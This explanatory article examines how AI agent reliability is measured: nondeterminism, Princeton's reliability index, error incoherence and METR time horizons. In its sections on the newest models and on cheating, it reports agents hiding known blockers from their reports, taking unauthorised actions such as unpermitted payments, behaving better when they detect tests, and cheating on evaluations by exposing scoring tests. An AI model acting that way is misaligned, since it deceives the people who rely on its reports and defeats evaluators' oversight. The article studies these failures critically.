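Errors could also cluster because some parts of a subject are more obscure than others, without one error causing the next. Chakrabarti therefore ran a larger model alongside the smaller one writing the response. Where the two diverged sharply, the software altered the smaller model's word probabilities to narrow the spread of their disagreement without changing the average disagreement. Unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35–74% in the six models tested. This suggests that many of the errors arise during writing and are not simply gaps in knowledge.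 Chakrabarti calls the result an upper limit because the method needs a stronger model at every step and the reported figures use the best setting found for each model.

### Heavier tails

The study also measured a tail directly, using the gap between each model's predictions and those of a larger reference model. The gap for a token is the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two models give it. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the gap is ln 2, or about 0.7. The average gap shrank from 1.17 for the smallest Qwen3 model in this comparison to 0.28 for the largest, but the distribution of gaps became heavier-tailed, with its excess kurtosis rising from 8.9 to 33.0.

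Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a normal distribution, and high when a few extreme values account for much of the variance. Chakrabarti concludes that larger models agree with the reference more on average but diverge further from it when they disagree.

Kurtosis cannot show that. Suppose the gap is zero on most tokens, but on a share p of them it is either +a or −a, with equal chances. The variance is pa² and the average fourth power is pa⁴, so the excess kurtosis is

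pa⁴ / (pa²)² − 3 = 1/p − 3.

The size of the disagreements, a, cancels out. The excess kurtosis is 9 if one token in 12 has a large disagreement and 33 if one in 36 does. A rise like the one in the study could therefore come from large disagreements becoming a third as common without getting bigger.

Other figures in the study suggest that the large gaps did shrink. Chakrabarti sorted tokens into three states according to their gaps. In the most extreme state, the average gap fell from 2.36 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.81 for the 8-billion one, and its standard deviation fell from 2.75 to 1.56.

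The data do support a lag. The average squared gap combines the models' average disagreement at each point with how much that disagreement varies between possible next tokens. Both parts shrank between the 1.7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models, but the variation shrank more slowly, so its share of the total rose from 31% to 49%. However, these figures measure disagreement with a larger model, which can itself be wrong.

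### The newest models

Developers' own tests from late 2026 are closer to everyday work. OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and office settings, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take destructive or unauthorised actions, such as losing data or making a payment without permission.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, also includes a simulation of the company's own coding work. Behaviour in the most serious category, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, was about half as common as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The two milder categories were almost exactly as common as before. The result here is the opposite of a lag in reliability, because the worst failures declined more than the minor ones.

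GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion GPT-6.2 Sol followed in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on their system card, reports OpenAI's main results. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, especially those that measure agents' work. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting what they had done, a failure that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls "blocker deception".

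Suppose an agent has to update a sales report and can't find last month's figures. It can stop and ask, or fill the table with older figures and say so. If it uses the older figures without saying so, the manager receives what looks like a finished report. This makes the failure harder to notice, as happened when wrong answers replaced GPT-3's gibberish.

The size of the problem is unclear. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's tests, but notes that the headline doesn't include what it was compared with. Doubling could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%, and a company would need to check the agent's work far more closely in the second case.

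GPT-6 Astra's improvements may also be smaller than they look. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, it may take fewer improper actions in a simulated office without taking fewer in a real one. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of being tested, and OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges to grow, and so sees unchanged scores as a sign of falling behind. But test awareness did not improve every result, since the GPT-6.2 models left out more obstacles.

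## Getting the same result on repeated runs

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. If an agent's model gives "approve" a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3, about three runs in ten will begin with a refusal. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same answer every time.

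Language models often give different answers when the same request is repeated. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 80 different answers from sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers put Feynman's birthplace in "Queens, New York" and 8 put it in "New York City".

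### Rounding, busy servers and forking paths

Repeated runs can give different results because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

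A server handles requests from many users in batches, and its fastest routines split up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Each user's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied, but if they change which token is chosen, every later token is based on different text. When the engineers switched to routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers in a test on a smaller model.

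A model that gives the same answer on every run can still be wrong, and small changes in the input can still change its answer. If it gives two actions almost equal probability, a customer who writes "pls" instead of "please" may change which action it takes.

Agents have more chances than chatbots to diverge between runs, because each action changes what the agent sees next. An agent handling a refund may open the customer's order first in one run, but in another it may open the refund policy first and then read the order with a particular rule in mind. On live websites, the pages can also change between runs.

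### What the Princeton team measured

In the Princeton study, the broadest on such variation, Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the team used only the 26 tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors.

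The researchers ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They also ran the tasks with five paraphrases that imitated hurried typing, with simulated tool failures, and with changed data formats, such as "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00:00". After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used another model, GPT-4o, to check for broken rules.

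From this they calculated twelve scores in four dimensions. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table shows the scores for the lowest- and highest-ranked agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard. The lowest-ranked is Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024.

| Dimension | Score | Lowest-ranked (16.7% accuracy) | Highest-ranked (74.6% accuracy) |
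|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| | Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| | Similar cost and time | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| | Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| | Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept when formats change | 0.94 | 0.98 |
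| | Accuracy kept under paraphrase | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| | Mildness of violations | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It is 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.87 for the top agent.

Both agents are more consistent from run to run in their mix of actions than in their order. An agent tends to use the same tools each time but in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues found this pattern across the models.

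### An error in the first version

Outcome consistency is the measure most directly relevant to repeated runs, and the preprint's formula for it was wrong. The score should be 1 when every run of a task ends the same way and 0 when half succeed and half fail. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the variance of the results is p(1 − p). The original formula divided an estimate of this variance by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the result from 1.

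For pass-or-fail results with a success rate of p, the observed variance and the largest possible variance are both p(1 − p). The variance estimate included the standard correction for small samples, which multiplies the observed variance by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. So whenever the outcomes differed, the ratio of the estimated variance to the largest possible variance was K/(K − 1), which is more than 1. This made the score negative, and the software replaced it with 0.

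Take an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five, so p = 0.8. The observed variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the estimate is 0.16 × 5/4 = 0.20. The old score was 1 − 0.20/0.16 = −0.25, which became 0. An agent that succeeded in only two runs out of five also got 0. The final version uses

consistency = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²,

which gives 0.36 at p = 0.8 and 0.04 at p = 0.4. Princeton blames the K/(K − 1) factor, but removing that factor alone would have made the ratio exactly 1 and left every mixed task at 0. The new formula works because it also divides by 0.25, the largest variance possible at any success rate.

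The corrected score is still as high for consistent failure as for consistent success. An agent with the same chance of success on every task scores 0.64 whether that chance is 90% or 10%. On the GAIA page of Princeton's dashboard, *Benchmark*, Claude 3 Haiku and the top-ranked agent both have an outcome consistency of 0.84, although their accuracies are 12.9% and 68.5%, respectively.

Both agents have a consistency of 0.84, which means that variation between runs of the same task contributes (1 − 0.84)/4 = 0.04 to the variance of each agent's results. The total variance is 0.129 × 0.871 = 0.11 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.685 × 0.315 = 0.22 for the top agent. Variation between runs therefore accounts for about 36% of the variance in Claude 3 Haiku's results, but only 19% in the top agent's.

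### What got better

Accuracy climbed steadily over the two years, while the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether the pattern has continued.

Calibration improved most clearly. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks where it reports 70% confidence. Early models often reported high confidence in work they had got wrong. Claude models were the best calibrated on both benchmarks, and on GAIA Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than it predicted. On τ-bench every model was still badly overconfident.

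An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating between its successes and failures. If it succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its reports to decide which results to check. The study measures discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 0.5. On τ-bench, the newer models generally did better than the older ones, though for most of them, discarding the least confident results still helped no more than discarding results at random. On GAIA, some of the newest models did worse. The most accurate agent there, with 79.2% accuracy, scored 0.57 on discrimination, while Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.73.

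Rewording also remained a problem for some models. Most coped well with failing tools, but some lost a good deal of accuracy when the same request was hastily paraphrased. The losses were larger on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because an airline request leads to only a few sensible actions however the customer phrases it, whereas a slightly different reading of one of GAIA's open questions can lead the agent to run a different web search.

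Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

### How far the index supports the headline

Between the lowest- and highest-ranked agents, reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.87, while the success rate rises from 16.7% to 74.6%. Comparing these gains directly overstates the lag, because reliability has less room to rise. The failure rate falls from 83.3% to 25.4%, about 30% of its initial value, while the shortfall in reliability, the distance from a perfect 1, falls from 0.31 to 0.13, about 42% of its initial value. Reliability still lags on this measure, but by much less. The comparison is rough, because the shortfall in an index isn't a failure rate.

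Some of the scores had little room to rise because the tests were mild. In the fault test, for example, even the weakest agent scored 1.00. The software triggered a fault on 20% of tool calls, but in the published code it then automatically retried the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of all calls returned an error to the agent.

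Other parts of the index make the stronger models look more reliable than they are. More than three quarters of the gap in reliability between the two agents comes from predictability, which enters the average through the Brier score. That score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that always reported 90% confidence would score 0.32 at 16.7% accuracy and 0.79 at 74.6%, without getting any better at judging when it will succeed. The two agents' actual scores were 0.43 and 0.84. Much of the measured gain in reliability could therefore be a by-product of higher accuracy.

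So the index isn't fully separate from capability, although Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics to be independent of it. They argue that more capable models won't necessarily become reliable, because only perfect accuracy guarantees reliability. Below that, the index is most useful for comparing agents with similar accuracy. For example, two agents on the dashboard have accuracies of 49.9% and 50.3%, but outcome consistencies of 0.67 and 0.55. The index is least useful when accuracies are far apart, as on GAIA, where an agent that gets 25.7% of questions right and one that gets 76.2% right both have an overall reliability of 0.82.

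An outside review of the preprint, posted on the open peer review platform PREreview, raises two further problems with the equally weighted average. Equal weights suit no particular use. A bank, for example, cares more about a wrong payment than about an unpredictable computing bill. And if consistent models also tend to be well calibrated, the average counts the same strength twice.

The τ-bench results also come from very little data. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists 20.5% accuracy on the 26 airline tasks. That matches 16 successes in 78 runs, or three runs per task, but no number of successes in 130 runs, or five per task, rounds to it. The results therefore appear to come from three runs per task. The 60.3% on Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page also fits three runs. With three runs, a single task that changes from unanimous to mixed results lowers outcome consistency by 0.034, which is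 more than the difference between the lowest- and highest-ranked agents in the table. Yet the dashboard gives these 26 tasks as much weight as GAIA's 165.

Agents tested on GAIA could find the answers in a file on the test machine or in copies of the benchmark online. The team blocked both routes before publishing the new results in the final version.

### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average would hide rare catastrophes. They treat safety as a constraint, so gains elsewhere can't offset any decline in it.

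However, their safety score is itself an average. They multiply the chance of a violation by the average severity of violations, then subtract the result from 1. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. One severe violation in 100 tasks therefore gives the same score, 0.99, as four minor ones.

The two components are more informative separately. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its airline runs, while GPT-5.2, from December 2025, did so in 5%, a far larger improvement than any in the overall index. But the average severity of the violations fell only slightly, from 0.70 to about 0.63. GPT-5.2's severity figure comes from only about four runs, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with failures becoming less frequent without becoming less severe. Across all models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

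### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

An accountant who always forgets the same tax rule needs a different remedy from one who makes a different slip each month. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two kinds of error in AI models with a standard statistical identity:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the right answer, and variance is how widely individual runs scatter around that average. The researchers define *incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

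In the paper's measure for programming, each failed check counts as an error of 1. If a model's code passes a given check in a share p of runs, the average error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Incoherence is the variance divided by the average error, so for a single check it equals p, the success rate.

Incoherence can therefore rise even as a model becomes more accurate and more consistent from run to run. If the success rate on a check goes from 60% to 90%, the error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and the variance falls from 0.24 to 0.09, but incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, rises from 60% to 90%.

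Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, running nearly every question at least 30 times. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repair, and questions about how a model would behave in situations such as being shut down. Errors were more incoherent on tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions.

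Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain why longer runs are more incoherent. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each science question and software repair into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was much more incoherent, although about as accurate. Yet when they gave models a larger reasoning budget on the science questions, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be more a symptom of a run that has gone wrong than a cause. The researchers think larger budgets help because they leave room to backtrack and correct errors.

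The larger the Qwen3 model, the less incoherent its errors were on easy general-knowledge questions and the more incoherent they were on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models.

Larger models were nevertheless more accurate at every level of difficulty, and they improved fastest on the hardest questions. Bias fell at a similar rate throughout, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones. In a made-up example, a small model has a squared bias of 0.40 and a variance of 0.20 on hard questions, while a large model has 0.15 for both. The large model has half the total error and a quarter less variance, so it is more consistent, but its incoherence is 50% rather than 33% because variance fell by a smaller proportion than squared bias.

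Rerunning a task can expose inconsistent errors, but not a mistake the model makes every time. It also can't undo a payment that an agent has already sent. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced systems to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They note, however, that their tasks had clear right answers, and that bias, meaning consistent error, could come to dominate if developers train a model towards the wrong target.

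### Making occasional success regular

Reinforcement learning tends to reduce this kind of inconsistency. A model attempts the same task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more probable. The model can't improve this way if it never succeeds, because there are no successful attempts to reinforce, or if it already succeeds every time. In a simple mathematical model of this process, the success rate p improves at a speed proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.01 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Training therefore helps most with tasks the model sometimes gets right.

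Suppose a model always succeeds on 40 of 100 tasks, succeeds half the time on another 40, and never succeeds on the last 20. Training then raises its success rate on the middle group to 95%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | 60% | 78% |
| At least one success in eight (pass@8) | 80% | 80% |
| Eight successes in eight (pass^8) | 40% | 67% |

The model can't do anything new, but it does what it could already do much more dependably. Here reliability rises faster than the average.

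Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had enough attempts. Training had made success more consistent but narrowed the range of problems the models could solve at all. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) disputed the narrowing in *ProRL*. After longer training on more varied tasks, their model beat the original even when both had many attempts, and solved some problems the original never did. Both studies found that training improved success on the first attempt.

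The evidence for agents is more mixed. Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models, which developers train heavily in this way, were generally more reliable than models without reasoning. But their accuracy improved more than their reliability, and on τ-bench they were not significantly more consistent.

One reason may be that new abilities usually start out unsteady. Suppose a later version of the model in the example always completes 20 of the tasks it used to get right half the time, and also begins to succeed half the time on the 20 it never managed. Its average rises from 60% to 80%, and the number of tasks it always completes rises from 40 to 60. But it still gives mixed results on 40 tasks, so its outcome consistency stays at 0.60.

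## Success rates on longer tasks

A task with many steps is like a series of runs that all have to succeed. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will get 70 steps in a row right only about 49% of the time (0.99^70 ≈ 0.49). Its chance of getting every step right is 82% for 20 steps and 13% for 200.

If an agent gets each step right with probability s, its chance of finishing falls to p after n steps, where

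n = ln p / ln s.

| Chance of failing a step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks with ten times as many steps at the same overall success rate. High reliability on long tasks still requires very rare errors. To finish a 70-step task 99% of the time, the agent can get only about one step in 7,000 wrong.

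The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that failures are independent, and that one mistake ruins the task. In practice, steps are rarely equally hard. For example, an agent booking a trip may fill in 69 simple form fields correctly but have only a 50% chance of choosing the right visa. Its success rate would then be 50%, and removing some of the simple fields would not raise it.

Failures also cluster. Suppose an agent works perfectly on 99 days out of 100 and gets everything wrong on the other day. It gets 99% of steps right on average and completes 99% of its 70-step tasks, compared with 49% if each step had an independent 1% chance of failure.

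Recovering from mistakes makes the biggest difference, though an agent can repair only the mistakes it notices. If a programming agent runs its code after each change, and so notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, its effective failure rate drops from 1% per step to 0.1%, and it completes 93% of 70-step tasks. Researchers have also got a system through a puzzle of over a million moves without an error by generating several attempts at each move and choosing between them by vote.

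### Measuring length in human time

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert, not by the agent's steps or running time. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite behind its published figures for early 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest take more than 20 hours. METR times professionals on most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours.

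Each agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. METR's Alexander Barry (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, sets out the model. It is equivalent to

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β,

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit finds two numbers for each agent. The first, h, is the task length at which the chance is 50%. The second, β, determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success.

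Solving for t gives the time horizon at any success rate p:

h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At a 50% success rate, the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is h. At 80%, the bracket is 1/4, so an agent with h = 8 hours and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 2 hours. METR derives both horizons from one curve rather than measuring them separately, so a failure on a task of any length can move both.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the horizons for recent models from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals. The ratio is the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon.

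| Model (2025–26) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Interval for 50% | Interval for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November) | 4.9 h | 49 min | 0.17 | 2.7–10.4 h | 21–105 min |
| GPT-5.2 (December) | 5.9 h | 66 min | 0.19 | 3.3–13.6 h | 32–132 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 12.0 h | 70 min | 0.10 | 5.3–60.6 h | 27–170 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 6.4 h | 90 min | 0.23 | 3.9–11.6 h | 52–159 min |
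| GPT-5.4 (March) | 5.7 h | 54 min | 0.16 | 3.1–12.8 h | 24–109 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April) | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 0.18 | 8.5–55.1 h | 1.6–6.7 h |

An office that can tolerate one failure in five can therefore give these agents tasks only a tenth to a quarter as long as the headline figure.

### Why the 80% horizon is so short

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. This is the 70-step calculation with minutes in place of steps. The success rate then has a half-life, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours succeeds on a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), or nearly 4 hours, but Opus 4.6's measured 80% horizon is 70 minutes.

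Differences between tasks of the same length can explain much of this gap. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 50 hours on familiar tasks and 1 hour on unfamiliar ones, and that tasks of every length are split evenly between the two kinds. Its overall success rate falls to 80% for 43-minute tasks, mainly because it fails on unfamiliar ones. The rate doesn't fall to 50% until tasks take 4.2 hours, because the agent still completes almost all the familiar ones. The ratio of these two lengths is 0.17, close to most of those in the table, even though the agent has a constant hazard on each kind of task.

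Repeated runs confirm that tasks of similar length differ a lot in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. If a task's length fully determined the chance of success and runs were independent, about 60% of sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. Much of the apparent randomness at a given length therefore comes from stable differences between tasks, as METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 also showed.

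Failures on very short tasks also flatten the curve, because the fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. If an agent fails one easy task in ten, a curve that predicts a 99.9% chance of success on each gets a penalty of −ln 0.001, or 6.9, for that one failure, while a curve that predicts 90% gets only 3.3 over all ten tasks. The fit therefore lowers its predictions for easy tasks, which it can do by making the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve falls to 80% at a shorter task length and can fall to 50% at a longer one.

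Barry measured the effect by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This made Opus 4.6's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Failures on easy tasks had been raising the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure. The 50% horizon fell substantially only for Opus 4.6, probably because its horizon was closest to the upper end of the suite, where there are few long tasks to constrain the curve.

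Errors in the human times flatten the curve further. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that when METR has no timed attempt and uses an estimate instead, 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. If METR lists a 4-hour task as taking 1 hour, an agent's failure on it counts as a failure on an easier task. A rough correction for these errors lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%, to 76 minutes.

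### Extending the curve to 99%

Many uses need a success rate well above 80%. The formula gives a horizon for any rate, and at 99% the bracketed term 1/p − 1 is 1/99. Opus 4.6's two published horizons imply a β of 0.59, and Mythos Preview's imply 0.80. The table compares the resulting horizons with those of constant-hazard agents that have the same 50% horizons.

| | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
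| Opus 4.6, METR's curve | 12.0 h | 70 min | 19 seconds |
| Opus 4.6, constant hazard | 12.0 h | 3.9 h | 10 minutes |
| Mythos Preview, METR's curve | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 3.4 minutes |
| Mythos Preview, constant hazard | 17.4 h | 5.6 h | 15 minutes |

On METR's curves, the 50% horizon grew by 45% between the two models, the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.7, and the 99% horizon by a factor of 11. Horizons at high success rates can therefore grow much faster than the 50% horizon, because a small change in the curve's slope greatly changes them.

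METR does not consider its data suitable for estimating a 99% horizon, the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time, and does not publish one. Measuring it would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. A few broken tasks or a different choice of method could also change the estimate. METR still expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons.

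In Barry's edited data for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is 9 hours and the 80% horizon is just over 2 hours. The formula then gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, which is longer than Mythos Preview's. Failures on short tasks were therefore enough to account for the whole elevenfold difference. Those failures may still be genuine. If an agent fails more than 1% of even the shortest tasks, it has no 99% horizon, whatever the curve implies. Barry also tried a version of the model that caps the chance of success at 99.5%, partly because research on human reliability suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts.

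### Whether the two horizons grow together

When METR published its figures for Opus 4.6, some commentators concluded that the 50% and 80% horizons were no longer growing at the same rate. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4 and the 80% horizon by only 1.4. If that had continued, agents would have kept taking on longer tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

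Two months later, the early Mythos Preview reversed most of the divergence. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 3.6 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 3.8. This fits METR's view that the two trends are very similar. However, the series has only three models, and the confidence intervals are wide enough that either horizon could have grown faster.

The differences in slope may also be mostly noise. Barry tested how well various curves predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. The best one gave every model the same slope and let only h vary. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope beat METR's standard method on all but one of their twelve measures of predictive accuracy. If the slope is the same for every model, the ratio between the two horizons is too, and neither the divergence in February nor the recovery in April happened. But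 a shared slope may predict better only because METR has too few tasks to estimate a separate slope for each model.

The tasks themselves could also change the ratio. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. They found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI models as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. As models improve, their 50% horizon crosses this flat stretch before their 80% horizon does, so the gap between the two could widen and then narrow even if the models improve at a steady rate. This matters most for models from before 2026, since every horizon in the table of recent models is above 30 minutes.

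If METR is right that the horizons grow in proportion, reliability on short tasks is not lagging by the ratio measure. Suppose β stays at 0.8 while the 50% horizon grows from 4 hours to 16. The failure rate on 4-hour tasks halves, from 50% to 25%. On 15-minute tasks it falls from 10% to 3.5%, which is a smaller drop in percentage points but a larger one in proportion. These rates are still averages, though, and are a poor guide to reliability on rare kinds of short task.

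### Too few long tasks

The clearest weakness of the horizons is that they rest on very few long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert, and none takes over 30 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, and that includes Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that human completion times are most often guesses for the longest tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. METR's David Rein called the same measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Even for the earlier Opus 4.5, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026), in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

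A few tasks can change a model's measured time horizon considerably. About 15% of the suite is public, and when Barry left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5–10%. The drop came almost entirely from a small group of public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. It succeeded every time on one task where Opus 4.5 had never succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are legitimate.

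Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more dependable than estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including people's failed attempts. The time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that defeats some experts is longer than it appears from the successful times alone. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are.

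The 80% horizons are especially disputed. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) uses a statistical model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and argues that these horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Barry's alternatives changed Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by a factor of two at most. Moss also found that steady exponential growth and accelerating growth fit the past data equally well, although they lead to very different forecasts.

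### When a model cheats

The results also depend on what counts as success. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) found more cheating by this OpenAI model than by any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed the tests METR would use for scoring. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

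| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count it as success | over 270 h | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That suits a user who wants working software, since a program written to fool the tests is useless. But it may understate the model's skill, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving those attempts out avoids that problem but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

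More than one model has cheated on long tasks. In spring 2026, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours for its *Frontier Risk Report* and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert. Cheating that reviewers miss makes an agent look more reliable on long tasks than it is.

### Newer models and everyday work

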